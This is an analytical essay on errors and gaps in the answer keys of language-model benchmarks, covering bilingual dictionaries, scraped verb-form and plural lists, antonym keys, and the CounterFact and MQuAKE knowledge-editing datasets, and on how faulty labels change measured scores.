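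They judged 18 of their own system's 20 "errors" to be acceptable translations and thought the other two might pass in some contexts. They judged 11 of VecMap's 20 to be acceptable. VecMap's real mistakes included *Shanghai* for the city of Tianjin and *intangible* for a word that means "tangible".

The samples are small, and Shi and colleagues were judging their own system and don't mention hiding which system each answer came from. But they don't seem to have been harsh on the rival system, VecMap, since they accepted its *Carpathian* as a translation of *Heishan*, which usually means Montenegro.

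In this case the gaps in the key put the better system at a disadvantage. As a system improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so missing answers account for a larger share of the points it still loses. In Bulgarian, the gaps exaggerated one system's lead because it happened to prefer the listed forms. An incomplete key can therefore make the difference between two systems look too large or too small, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

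Shi and colleagues also took 200 Chinese words from the test set and judged the translations from both the MUSE key and their own system. They accepted 93.4% of the key's pairs and 96.6% of the system's, so the key used to score the system had a higher error rate than the system itself. The key contained 78.8% of all the acceptable pairs they found. Its real coverage is lower if there are good translations that neither source listed.

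The 6.6% error rate is much higher than that of the 2019 audit, which found only a handful of invalid pairs. Chinese may be harder for the tool, but the judges were also deciding whether each translation was acceptable rather than checking its part of speech. Shi and colleagues looked at 400 Chinese words in their system's dictionary and found 17 translation errors, compared with 14 in Google Translate's versions of the same words. A single-word error rate of around 4% therefore seems normal for automatic translation of that period.

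They judged 14 of their system's 20 supposed English-to-Chinese errors acceptable. Three of the four clear mistakes were English words left untranslated, such as *omnibus*. They trace this copying to the dictionary, which lists many English words as their own Chinese translations. The system learned which pairs to accept from the dictionary's training portion, so it apparently learned to accept copied words.

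A dictionary written by people should have fewer such entries, but it can still have gaps. Izbicki built test sets from Wiktionary, which volunteers edit, and used them to score VecMap models trained on either Wiktionary or MUSE. The models trained on MUSE did better in 22 of 45 languages, even though the answers came from Wiktionary. He concludes that Wiktionary is incomplete, and notes that it favours dictionary forms. Choe and colleagues give the example of the French *travaillé* ("worked"), whose entry only points to the infinitive *travailler*. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019) addresses this gap with 40 dictionaries in ten languages that include the full range of word forms.

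### What the cognate filter and the one-answer rule leave

Todd and colleagues don't define the cognates they removed from the MUSE dictionaries. The training and test parts of each dictionary together have 6,500 source words, and after the removal 4,705 pairs remained for French, 5,154 for German and 5,200 for Spanish. If each English word appears once, the filter removed 28% of the words for French, 21% for German and 20% for Spanish. The 2019 clean-up removed 21% of the German test words and 22% of the Spanish ones, nearly all of them names. The similar percentages for German and Spanish suggest that the filter mainly removed pairs with identical spelling, but they don't prove that it removed the same words as the clean-up.

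Such a filter would remove failed translations like *tea → tea* as well as names. It would also remove correct pairs such as *taxi → taxi*, which does little harm in a test meant to rule out copying. It would leave names that are spelled differently in each language, such as *London → Londres*.

The filter could also remove correct answers. Suppose a German dictionary lists both *Computer* and *Rechner* for *computer*. If the filter works on pairs and ignores capitals, it deletes *Computer* and leaves *Rechner* as the only right answer, even though *Computer* is at least as common in German. A model that answers *Computer* is then marked wrong. Removing the English word and all its translations from the test would avoid this.

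GPT-4 picked one translation for each word that had several, which removed conflicts such as the two Spanish entries for *answer*. The apparent hand check of its picks should also have removed many bad translations. But Todd and colleagues describe this step only for words with more than one entry. If the tool gave a word just one translation and it was wrong, nothing in their procedure would have caught it.

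The rule of keeping one translation per word also discards good answers. The 2019 annotators saw more than 2,000 pairs for 1,500 words, so the rule would drop at least a quarter of the pairs. If the dictionary originally covered 79% of acceptable pairs, as in the Chinese sample, at most about 59% would remain. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different languages. Scores should fall much less than coverage, because models usually give a common translation and GPT-4 probably chose common ones too. However, a model that shares GPT-4's preferences has an advantage under such a key, even if it doesn't translate better.

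Missing word forms may matter less here than they did in Bulgarian. French has four forms of *exceptional*, and Choe and colleagues list all of them among its top five translations: *exceptionnel*, *exceptionnelle*, *exceptionnels* and *exceptionnelles*. Under Todd and colleagues' first-token scoring, a model gets the point for any of them if all four begin with the same token. But each form of a short adjective may be a single token, in which case the masculine and feminine count as different answers. Synonyms seldom begin with the same letters, so first-token scoring rarely gives a model credit for a good synonym that the key leaves out.

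## Verb forms, plurals and antonyms taken from scraped lists

Most English verbs have only one past tense, so missing synonyms cause less trouble here than in translation, and copying errors are the bigger risk. Hendel and colleagues parsed their past tenses and gerunds from a GitHub list that, according to Ecosyste.ms' *english-verbs-conjugates*, covers all English verbs in all tenses. The list's author created it in 2017 and last changed it in October 2018. Nobody seems to have published a count of its errors, but researchers have examined similar lists closely.

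### From a web table to a list of pairs

A conjugation list often starts as a table on a web page, with a column for each tense. One script downloads the page and assigns each cell a tense, mostly based on the cell's position. A second script then pairs the present-tense column with the past-tense column.

The first version of UniMorph, a free database of inflected words, took its word forms from tables in Wiktionary. As *UniMorph 2.0* (2018) explains, the program had to tell word forms from headings, match each form to its headings, and convert the headings into standard grammatical labels. It used rules of thumb based on statistics, appearance and position. The result covered 952,530 words in 350 languages but was "very error-prone", because Wiktionary's tables varied more than the rules allowed for. For many words, the program systematically attached forms to the wrong labels.

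In a table of English verb forms, a shift of one column is easy to overlook. A script that reads past participles instead of past tenses wrongly records *go → gone* and *take → taken*. But it records *walk → walked* correctly, because the two forms are the same for regular verbs, and *put → put*, because that verb doesn't change at all. Someone who checks only a handful of regular verbs would miss the error.

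Some verbs have more than one past tense. *English Irregular Verbs*, a list on the JavaScript package site npm, gives both *wove* and *weaved* for *weave*, and both *was* and *were* for *be*, so the user has to choose. A script that takes the first form records *wove*, while one that saves each form in turn under the same verb overwrites *wove* with *weaved*. Spelling variants such as *learned* and *learnt* cause the same problem. The past tense of *hang* also depends on the meaning, since people hung pictures but hanged criminals. A prompt made of single words can't show which meaning is intended, so a fair key needs to accept both forms.

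Other errors come from software that applies the regular rule too widely. The npm script *English verbs conjugation* relies on the user to supply a list of irregular verbs. Without one, it adds *-ed*, so *go* would become *goed*. A larger dictionary of verb forms on GitHub combines entries from the Oxford and Longman learner's dictionaries with an automatic list that "may contain errors, non-verbs or even non-words". Users can download the two parts separately or as one merged file, which includes the unchecked entries.

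### Faulty labels in Wiktionary data

*Weird Inflects but OK* (Gorman, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed count of such errors. It covers a 2017 competition in which programs received a word and a grammatical description, such as *hug* and "past tense", and had to produce *hugged*. The organisers took most of the data from UniMorph. Gorman and colleagues chose the two best systems and 12 of the 52 languages, with 1,000 test items per language. Using dictionaries and grammars, they classified all 1,701 answers that did not match the key. Where two people judged the same language, they agreed on 86–95% of cases.

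The paper reports that "nearly one quarter" of the apparent errors were faults in the gold data, but its tables suggest a larger share. The paper identifies 306 test items with faulty labels, and both systems usually missed the same ones. Subtracting each system's other mistakes from its total leaves 274 misses on the faulty items for one system and 268 for the other, which together make up 542 of the 1,701 errors, or 32%. The published figure may count shared misses differently.

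| Language | Test items with a faulty label | Share of the two systems' errors that fell on these items |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 119 of 1,000 | 55% |
| Hungarian | 83 of 1,000 | 58% |
| Romanian | 54 of 1,000 | 39% |
| Spanish | 7 of 1,000 | 25% |
| English (verbs only) | 3 of 1,000 | 10% |
| German | 3 of 1,000 | 3% |
| All twelve languages | 306 of 12,000 | 32% |

Fewer than 1% of the Spanish labels were faulty, but they accounted for a quarter of the errors because the two systems made only 52 errors between them.

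Of the 306 faults, 272 arose when UniMorph's software extracted the tables, 23 were mistakes in Wiktionary itself, and 11 were missing variants. Most of the Hungarian extraction errors were forms assigned to the wrong cell, such as *lagúnák* ("lagoons"), which is nominative but was labelled accusative. In Romanian, the software extracted the heading "definite articulation" as a word form. In Latin, it removed the marks for long vowels from the dictionary forms but kept them in the inflected forms. *Malus* ("unpleasant") and *mālus* ("apple tree") then look identical in the input, so a system has to guess the vowel length even if the label is correct.

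The mistakes in Wiktionary were mostly isolated slips, such as the Spanish *demarce* for *demarque*. The missing variants were mostly Finnish. For example, *omena* ("apple") has five acceptable genitive plurals, but UniMorph lists only one.

These counts are lower bounds, because Gorman and colleagues looked only at answers that disagreed with the key. Both systems were trained on 10,000 examples per language from the same database. If the software had swapped two cells in every table, the systems would have learned the swap, and their wrong answers would have matched the key.

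Liu and Hulden (2022) ran into the same limit in *Detecting Annotation Errors in Morphological Data with the Transformer*. They corrupted some entries in inflection tables, trained models to predict each form from the others, and flagged every form that differed from the prediction. This caught nearly all the corrupted entries, though it worked least well on swapped cells. It can't detect a mistake that runs through most of the data. They used Finnish, German, Russian and Spanish because that data had already been vetted in several competitions, and they doubt that many other UniMorph languages are as clean. The 2019 audit supports that choice, since it found 3 to 11 faulty labels per 1,000 items in those four languages.

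Other researchers have also had trouble with UniMorph. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* found that its Czech verb forms were incorrect and that it had no nouns or adjectives for the Romance languages, and so used a new scrape of Wiktionary instead. *Lexical databases for computational analyses* (Malouf, Ackerman and Semenuks, 2020) argues that a database needs to meet a much higher standard when linguists use it to test hypotheses. Slides from GDR LIFT's *Webinaire ILFC* (2025) list UniMorph's crowdsourced origin among the reasons not to use it. In the 2019 counts, however, the extraction software caused almost twelve times as many faults as Wiktionary's volunteers did, which suggests that crowdsourcing is not the main problem.

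The English items were all verb forms, so the figure of 3 in 1,000 is the closest published evidence about past-tense keys. It suggests that a scraped list of English verbs can contain few errors. However, Hendel and colleagues used a different list, and a different script may have introduced other errors.

### Plurals that break the rule

Hendel and colleagues illustrate their plural task with *cat → cats*, but *cat* shouldn't be in their source. According to its readme, GitHub's *irregular-plurals* includes a noun only if rules such as adding *-es* after *sh* or changing *-y* to *-ies* don't produce its plural. (The printed rules don't actually cover the plain *-s* of *cats*, but the author presumably took that for granted.)

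A test built from this list mostly measures whether a model has memorised exceptions. A model that added *-s* or *-es* to every noun would score close to zero, even though it would be right about the great majority of English nouns. The examples in the prompt can't help much with the form. *Foot → feet* shows that the task is to give a plural, but not that the plural of *bacterium* is *bacteria*. Nadaf classes plurals under "regular grammatical rules", so the two suites may test different abilities under the same name.

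The past-tense task has less of this bias because a list of all English verbs contains mostly regular ones. The difference between the two scores therefore partly reflects the difference between regular and irregular words.

Irregular nouns are also more likely to have a second plural. The readme gives *cactus → cacti* as an example, but Knowadays' usage guide *Cacti or Cactuses?* accepts the regular plurals *cactuses* and *hippopotamuses* as well as *cacti* and *hippopotami*. If the key lists only *cacti*, a model that correctly answers *cactuses* is marked wrong.

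Lists of irregular plurals often include nouns that don't change, such as *sheep*, and a model can get these right by repeating the input. This may help explain why, with no examples in the prompt, the LLaMA models scored 15–24% on plurals but only 1–2% on past tenses.

### Antonyms

A complete key is hardest to write for antonyms. Most words have no antonym, as HyperDic's *English Dictionary of Antonyms* points out. Others have several, depending on the sense. The opposite of *light* is *dark* for a room and *heavy* for a suitcase. Even a single sense can have more than one antonym, such as *sad* and *unhappy* for *happy*.

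Todd and colleagues added the function vector for antonyms to GPT-J while it completed ordinary sentences about a word's meaning. In their examples, the model gave *finite* for *limitless*, *heal* for *injure* and *divorce* for *marriage*. These are sensible answers, but a key that listed only *limited* as the opposite of *limitless* would mark *finite* wrong. Across five sentence templates, accuracy with the vector ranged from 46% to 68%. Those figures don't show how many of the answers marked wrong were good antonyms missing from the key.

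Todd and colleagues merged the separate lists of adjectives, nouns and verbs in the research dataset behind that key. This adds to the ambiguity because the model is no longer given the part of speech. For example, the opposite of *close* is *open* if it is a verb but *distant* if it is an adjective. The team used GPT-4 and a hand check to reduce words with several opposites to one answer each, but doesn't report how many words needed this.

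Keeping one answer per word also breaks a symmetry. If *simple* is the opposite of *complex*, then *complex* is the opposite of *simple*. But when *difficult* and *complex* both have *simple* as their opposite, the entry for *simple* can name only one of them. Todd and colleagues use the symmetry to argue that no fixed vector $v$ can turn every word's vector into that of its opposite just by addition. For a pair of opposites with vectors $w$ and $w'$, it would need to satisfy

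$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w.$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the two words would have the same vector. One pair that works in both directions, such as *big* and *small*, is enough for this argument, so the one-way entries don't weaken it.

Hendel and colleagues don't describe how they handled words with several opposites. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a study that breaks task vectors into simpler components, reuses the antonym task from their repository.

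Scoring can also accept wrong answers. Under Nadaf's text search, a model that only repeated *unhappy* would get the point for *unhappy → happy*, because *unhappy* contains *happy*. The same can happen with any antonym formed by removing a prefix.

### Comparing scores across tasks

Hendel and colleagues published separate scores for each task. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the key when the prompt included examples. Pythia is another family of open models, and the version shown is the smallest model in the study.

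| Task | Source of the key | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | Scraped conjugations | 92 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| Present to gerund | Scraped conjugations | 90 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| Singular to plural | List of irregular plurals | 80 | 88 | 90 | 78 |
| Antonyms | GitHub list | 70 | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| Spanish to English | Automatic lookup | 92 | 88 | 88 | 82 |
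| French to English | Automatic lookup | 70 | 72 | 78 | 82 |
| Previous letter | Program | 53 | 50 | 80 | 48 |

LLaMA 30B scored 100% on past tenses, 82% on antonyms and 78% on French to English. These scores are consistent with a cleaner answer key for past tenses but don't prove it, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. If each task had about 50 test queries, as seems likely, the gap between past tenses and French is 11 items, which is too large to attribute to chance, while the gap between antonyms and French is only two.

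The perfect score implies that all 50 labels were acceptable, unless the model made the same mistakes as the list, perhaps by picking them up from the examples. If 6% of the labels in the list were false, a random sample of 50 would contain no false ones only about 5% of the time ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$), so the true rate is probably below 6%. Missing variants could still be common, because a model that answers *learned* is marked correct even if the key leaves out *learnt*.

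A low score is much harder to interpret. A model can do badly even when the key is nearly faultless. LLaMA 13B scored just 50% on the previous-letter task, although a program wrote the key and only *a* lacks an obvious answer. In French to English, Pythia 2.8B scored 82%, while the much larger LLaMA 30B scored 78%. This makes it less likely that errors in the key limited LLaMA 30B's score, but the difference is only two items, and the models may have been tested on different words because their tokenizers differ.

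Nadaf found a similar pattern with newer models. With function vectors added, Llama-3.1-8B got 89% of past tenses, 85% of plurals, 83% of English–Spanish translations and 74% of antonyms right. Antonyms again came last, perhaps because they are harder or because their keys omit more good answers. Before the experiments, Nadaf predicted 45–60% for antonyms and only 35–55% for past tenses. Intuitions about which task is harder are therefore a poor guide to how much of the gap comes from the key.

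## Facts and counterfactual facts taken from knowledge bases

Employers, citizenships and heads of government change far more often than past tenses and plurals do. Researchers often copy facts about them from Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit. Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). A script can turn these triples into questions and answers, and it can make a false fact by swapping the object.

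Hendel and colleagues took their four knowledge tasks from CounterFact, which is based on knowledge-base triples. They presumably used only the true answers. Editing experiments also use the false ones, so errors in either set can affect them.

### How a script builds a CounterFact record

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes how CounterFact's 21,919 records came about. For each record, the procedure goes like this:

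1. Take a fact from ParaRel, an earlier collection that combines Wikidata facts with hand-written sentence templates. One such fact could be that LeBron James plays basketball.
2. Pick one of the templates for that relation, such as "… plays the sport of", and insert the subject.
3. Draw a false object from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, which in this case are other sports. The draw is weighted, presumably so that common objects come up more often.
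4. Pick two more templates, to test whether an edit carries over to other wordings.
5. Query Wikidata for other subjects with the same true object, and sample ten prompts about them. These answers should stay the same after the edit.

Experimenters measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the false object, or foil. Drawing the foil from the same relation makes it plausible, which matters because a model could reject "LeBron James plays the sport of Paris" without knowing anything about him. But a plausible object is also more likely to be true of the subject, and the paper describes no check that the drawn object is false.

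### Facts that have changed or have several answers

Wikidata changes constantly, often for reasons unrelated to events in the world. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared copies from April 2021 and April 2023 to find facts that had changed. Most of the differences came from reorganising the database. For example, the *Encyclopédie* had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The team therefore hand-picked six relations whose changes were likely to be real, such as a country's head of government.

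One of their updates replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, who left office as prime minister in July 2024. The label is still correct in an editing experiment, because the experiment defines Sunak as the right answer. Someone who used the same list to test what a model knows would mark the current prime minister as a wrong answer.

A supposedly false fact can also have been true for a while. The counterfactual part of the same dataset includes an edit that makes Parag Agrawal the chief executive of Twitter, a job he held from November 2021 to October 2022.

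Other relations have several true objects at once. People can have two citizenships, and many speak more than one language. This causes few problems for CounterFact's main test, which compares only the new object with the old one and so doesn't penalize a model for preferring a third answer. But in a suite like Hendel and colleagues', the old object is the only gold label, so a model that names a person's other native language gets no credit.

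### False answers that turn out to be true

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) includes a record about the Dutch designer Irma Boom in which the new language is Russian. That fact is probably false, but if the script had drawn English, it would probably have been true, since most Dutch people speak English. The risk of drawing a true object is therefore highest for relations with several true objects, especially if some are common. If English made up a fifth of the weighted pool of languages, at least a fifth of the draws for people like Boom would be true.

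Nobody seems to have counted how many of the "false" objects in CounterFact are actually true. The scores of unedited models give only a vague idea. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, GPT-2 XL assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one in 22% of records before any edit, and the larger GPT-J does so in 16%. Some of these false objects may happen to be true, but in many cases the model is probably wrong. The lower figure for GPT-J fits with this, because a better model should make fewer errors, but there is no reason for it to assign a lower probability to a "false" object that is true.

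In *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) had to discard many generated answers because they were correct. They wanted wrong answers to trivia questions, each with a supporting passage, to train models to rely on a given text instead of memory. Google's PaLM 2 model wrote 24 passages and answers per question. More than 30% of the answers were identical to the gold label, and the researchers removed these with a string comparison. Reading some of the rest, they found many correct answers in a different form, such as *Plutos* for *Plutus* or *30s* for *1930*. They then asked PaLM 2 whether each remaining answer meant the same as the gold label, which removed more than 45% of what was left.

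The two filters together discarded at least 61% of the examples. CounterFact's rate is surely much lower, because its script draws objects at random, whereas PaLM 2's answers were attempts at the correct one. Still, the example shows that comparing strings isn't enough, and even the second filter missed some true answers. For a question about which country borders Algeria and Libya, the final dataset has Niger as a counterfactual answer, although both Niger and Tunisia border the two countries.

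Researchers still make false facts by random draw. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies how models judge statements as true or false. It starts from Known-Facts, a list of 1,209 true facts from the team behind CounterFact. For each fact, the researchers draw another object at random from the same relation, excluding only the recorded object. They warn that the false side is their own construction and that "any error in it is ours".

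An accidental truth is worse in this experiment than in an editing test, because the key labels a true statement as false. Ahmad and colleagues then keep only the pairs in which the model judges both statements as the key does. This should remove accidental truths that the model knows, but not those it wrongly judges false, whether through ignorance or a guess that happens to match the key.

A script could also check whether Wikidata lists the drawn object for that subject. That would catch a second citizenship if a volunteer had entered it. But a missing entry doesn't show that a statement is false, since Wikidata may list only one of the languages a person speaks.

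### Awkward prompts and answers that should change too

Each template belongs to a relation, so the same wording has to work for hundreds of subjects. "Irma Boom spoke the language" sounds odd because Boom is alive, though the past tense would suit a historical figure. Odd wording might change a model's answer, and the score would then partly reflect the wording. Known-Facts also includes prompts with extra text added to the templates. Ahmad and colleagues don't use these prompts because the additions aren't well-formed for every record.

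The prompts whose answers should stay the same can be wrong for a different reason. Wang, Tang and colleagues give the example of the German chemist Carl Bosch. If an edit makes him a Canadian citizen, his gender shouldn't change, but a model might reasonably infer that he was born in Canada. A test whose answer key still lists Germany as his birthplace would count this inference as damage.

One study used GPT-4 to judge whether each test was related to the edit, and filtered its dataset accordingly. The dataset combines 1,683 records from CounterFact and a similar collection. The researchers then edited GPT-J with ROME, the method CounterFact was made for. On unrelated attributes of the edited subject, the model preferred the true answer to the newly inserted object in 80% of cases before the edit, but in only 12% afterwards. GPT-4 may have misjudged some tests, but a few bad labels can't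 explain a drop of 68 points. The damage from editing is real, even if an unfiltered test might measure it less accurately.

### MQuAKE and its chains of facts

CounterFact normally tests one edited fact at a time. MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, uses multi-hop questions, which take several facts to answer, to test whether a model also draws the right conclusions from edits. For example, answering "Where is the headquarters of the company that employed WALL-E's creator?" takes three facts: the creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar is based in Emeryville.

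The item's two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Wikidata lists the university as Watt's employer, so the new answer is Beijing.

The team built the counterfactual part of the dataset in five steps:

1. They chose 37 common relations by hand and kept the fifth of Wikidata's entities with the most links on Wikipedia.
2. They collected chains of two to four triples in which each object is the subject of the next triple.
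3. They dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall.
4. They had GPT-3.5 write three questions for each chain. A model gets the point if it answers any of the three correctly.
5. A script replaced one or more objects with others from the same relation and followed the new chain to its end. The team kept the edits only if the final answer changed.

The third step probably removed many false triples, because GPT-J is unlikely to have learned the same mistake that a Wikidata volunteer made. That step wouldn't remove a triple that is true but incomplete. The result was 9,218 items, and most studies use a subset of 3,000. The temporal set has another 1,868 items, which use the real changes between the two copies of Wikidata.

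To see how methods cope with many edits, the team divided the 3,000 items into groups of 1, 100, 1,000 or all 3,000. They inserted all the edits of a group at once and then asked its questions. However, the script had worked out each item's answer from that item's own edits. Let $E_i$ be the edits of item $i$, let $E$ be all the edits in the test, and let $a_i(\cdot)$ be the correct answer to item $i$ under a given set of edits. The label is correct only if

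$$a_i(E) = a_i(E_i).$$

If another item's edit changes a fact that item $i$ depends on, the two sides can differ.

### One item's edit and another item's answer

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team despite the shared surname, checked how often this happens. In one example, item 126 asks which continent contains the actor Kamal Haasan's country of citizenship. The label is Asia because he is a citizen of India. Item 482 asks for the capital of his country of citizenship, and its edit makes him a citizen of the United States.

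Suppose an experimenter applies the edit from item 482 but leaves item 126 unedited. If the edit works, the model should now answer item 126 with North America. The key still lists Asia, so the model gets the point only if the edit fails.

Two edited items can conflict in the same way. Item 1570 asks who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen works, and item 1968 asks the same about the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. Both cities are Helsinki. Item 1570's edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented, while item 1968's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish. With both edits in place, the right answer to item 1968 is Tolkien, but the answer in the key is Shakespeare.

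The auditors wrote a program to find such conflicts and ran it on random samples of edited items. The percentages in the table are shares of the unedited or edited items in each sample.

| Items edited, out of 3,000 | Unedited items with a conflict | Edited items with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,013 (69%) | 14 (14%) |
| 1,000 | 1,772 (89%) | 265 (27%) |
| 2,000 | 910 (91%) | 619 (31%) |
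| 3,000 | No unedited items left | 998 (33%) |

Editing 100 items can affect 2,013 others because many chains share the same facts. The dataset has only 37 relations and favours well-known entities. For instance, an edit to the official language of the United States affects every chain that uses that fact. In the temporal set, 100 edited items conflict with 1,421 of the 1,868 items, or 76%.

Some of these labels may still be correct. The program flags an item if another item's edit changes the object of a triple on its path, but it doesn't check whether the final answer changes. If an edit had made Haasan a citizen of Japan, the program would have flagged item 126 even though Asia would still be correct. The counts are therefore upper limits on the number of labels that these conflicts make wrong.

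### Which figures apply to the original test

The largest figures, 2,013 items and 76% of the temporal set, apply only if the experimenter also scores unedited items. Zhong, Wu and colleagues scored only the edited ones, as did most later studies. The right-hand column gives the figures for their protocol. Conflicts affect no labels in tests of a single item, and up to a third of the labels when all 3,000 are edited. In the temporal set, only one item has a conflict when all 1,868 are edited.

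The auditors have good reason to score unedited items too, because an editing method may handle new facts well but interfere with old ones, and a test of edited items alone wouldn't reveal this. One of their questions is about the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. The model correctly names India, but the editing method then retrieves an irrelevant edit, which states that Carnatic music comes from Poland, and the next step is to find the capital of Poland. Testing for this kind of failure requires reliable labels for the unedited items, which are the labels that conflict most often.

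The same problem can arise whenever someone combines items written for separate use. When the auditors adapted the ripple-effects test by Cohen and colleagues to apply many edits at once, they had to resolve 23 contradictory edits and 124 conflicts between items. None of these were errors in the original test, which applies one edit at a time.

### Omitted steps and other faults

The auditors found that in 672 of the 3,000 items, all three generated questions left out information from the chain. One chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion. GPT-3.5 turned this into questions such as "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?" If an edit changes his employer, the label changes too, but the question doesn't mention an employer, so answering it as written doesn't require the edit.

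This problem affects the test however many items are edited. The full counterfactual set has 2,830 such items (31%), and the temporal set has 233 (12%). To find them, the auditors listed synonyms for each relation and looked for questions that used none of them. They acknowledge that the lists can't be exhaustive, so some of the 672 questions may express the relation in words they didn't list.

The remaining faults are rare. In one item, Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang, and in two others Fiat does, so no model can satisfy all three at once. Four items in the subset and 47 in the full set are duplicates.

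The audit compares the items with one another and with their chains, but it doesn't check whether the triples are true. The Helsinki items have two problems that a conflict check wouldn't find. Helsinki has two official languages, Finnish and Swedish, so the chain is incomplete even before any edit. The original key also names Mikael Agricola as the creator of Finnish, but he developed its written form in the sixteenth century, long after people began speaking it. The number of faulty items could therefore be higher than the audit's count, even though some of the flagged labels are correct.

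### How the scores changed

The auditors corrected the dataset, mainly by hiding conflicting edits and rewriting the questions, and then tested two methods on the original and corrected versions. MeLLo, from the original MQuAKE paper, stores edits as sentences outside the model. It breaks a question into steps and looks for a relevant edit at each one. GWalk, the auditors' own method, stores edits as triples and looks up the subject first and then the relation. Both methods used Vicuna-7B. The percentages are for all 3,000 items with 1,000 edited, and for the temporal set with every item edited.

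| Test | MeLLo | GWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3,000 items | 14.4 | 36.1 |
| Corrected 3,000 items | 14.6 | 57.4 |
| Original temporal set | 30.8 | 46.4 |
| Corrected temporal set | 44.4 | 54.9 |

On the 3,000 items, correcting the key barely changed MeLLo's score but raised GWalk's by 21 points. A plausible reason is that MeLLo fails most questions under either key, often because it retrieves the wrong edit. GWalk retrieves the right edit more often, so more of its correct answers were marked wrong under the faulty key. The auditors built both the corrected key and GWalk, which benefits from it, but their rule for finding conflicts is mechanical and doesn't depend on GWalk.

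GWalk's original score also confirms that methods can earn points on some flagged items. With 1,000 edits, the program flags 2,037 of the 3,000 items. A method that earned no points on those items could score at most 32%, but GWalk scored 36%. Either some of the flagged labels are correct, or GWalk sometimes missed an edit and gave the outdated answer listed in the key.

MeLLo gained more than GWalk on the temporal set. The improvement probably comes from the questions, all of which the auditors had Llama 3.1 rewrite. Conflicts can't explain it, since only one item has a conflict when all items are edited. MeLLo gained 13.5 points although only 12% of the original questions had left something out, so clearer wording may have helped with the others too. Differences in setup can affect scores even more. Zhong, Wu and colleagues reported 51.3% for MeLLo on the original temporal set with another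 version of Vicuna, about 20 points more than the auditors got.

The auditors also corrected one type of fault at a time, using GWalk with Llama-3.1-8B. When all 3,000 items were edited, resolving the conflicts between edited items raised the score from 39.6% to 71.4%. This setting has no unedited items, so the faults seriously distort results under the original protocol as well. The 32-point gain is close to the share of items that the program flagged, 33%.

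When only 100 items were edited, the same correction raised the score on those items from 38% to 70%. This 32-point rise is hard to explain, because the program had flagged only 14 of 100 edited items in its sample. Something else probably changed between the two runs, so I would rely more on the result for all 3,000 items.

*DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that doesn't depend on the auditors' method. Wang, Chen and colleagues too found 998 items with conflicts when all 3,000 were edited, and removed them. With GPT-3.5 and all items edited, the score of their own method, DeepEdit, then rose from 38.0% to 53.7%, and MeLLo's from 20.0% to 25.1%.

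DeepEdit's answers matched the key on about 1,140 of the 3,000 items and about 1,075 of the 2,002 that remained, so they matched it on only about 65 of the 998 removed items, or 6.5%. The removed items are harder because their chains are longer on average, but length alone is unlikely to explain so low a score, since DeepEdit scored 48% on a separate set in which every question has four steps and four edits. Most of the 998 labels were therefore probably wrong.

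### Versions still in use

The original MQuAKE team confirmed the auditors' findings and released a revised subset in September 2024. It resolves the conflicts between edited items, which removes conflicts under the original protocol. Zhong, Lu and colleagues found that 633 of its items still have questions with missing information. It also has 17 duplicates, more than the first version. If an experimenter edits 1,000 items and also scores the rest, 1,591 unedited items have conflicts. The revised subset has fewer four-step questions, 729 instead of 1,000, so even a method unaffected by the errors could score differently on it.

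Some methods also train on faulty items. PokeMQA, another editing method, trains some of its components on the 6,218 items outside the original subset and is then tested on the subset. The auditors report that these training items contain the same kind of conflicts.

CounterFact has been used more widely. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses the first 2,000 CounterFact records to test editing on Mamba, a non-transformer model. The study by Ahmad and colleagues still used the related Known-Facts list in 2026.

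It is unclear how many papers from 2026 use the original MQuAKE or the partly fixed version. Multi-hop tests are still common in research on editing. For example, *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method beats all the baselines on multi-hop reasoning. That paper may not have used a faulty dataset, but readers of any such result need to know which version it comes from, because scores can differ between versions. With the same model and 1,000 edits, GWalk scored 36% on the original subset, 41% on the revised one and 57% on the auditors' version.

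## How label errors change measured capability

When the auditors of MQuAKE corrected its answer key, GWalk's score rose by 21 points while MeLLo's hardly moved. A short formula explains how a faulty key can cost one model so much more than another. Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer to a share $a$ of the items. The key and its scoring rule credit only a share $g$ of those answers, because some labels are false and others leave out good alternatives. The model's other answers are unacceptable, but the key may credit a share $b$ of them anyway. The score is then

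$$s = ag + (1-a)b.$$

A model with $a = 0.90$ answers 180 of 200 items acceptably. With $g = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, it gets 171 points for those answers and 2 points for its 20 unacceptable ones, so it scores 173 out of 200, or 86.5%. With a perfect key ($g = 1$ and $b = 0$), it would score 90%.

### The scoring ceiling

A model that always answers acceptably has $a = 1$, so its score is $g$. The scoring ceiling is therefore the highest $g$ that any such model could reach. If no duplicate entries have conflicting labels, this ceiling is the share of items for which the key lists at least one acceptable answer.

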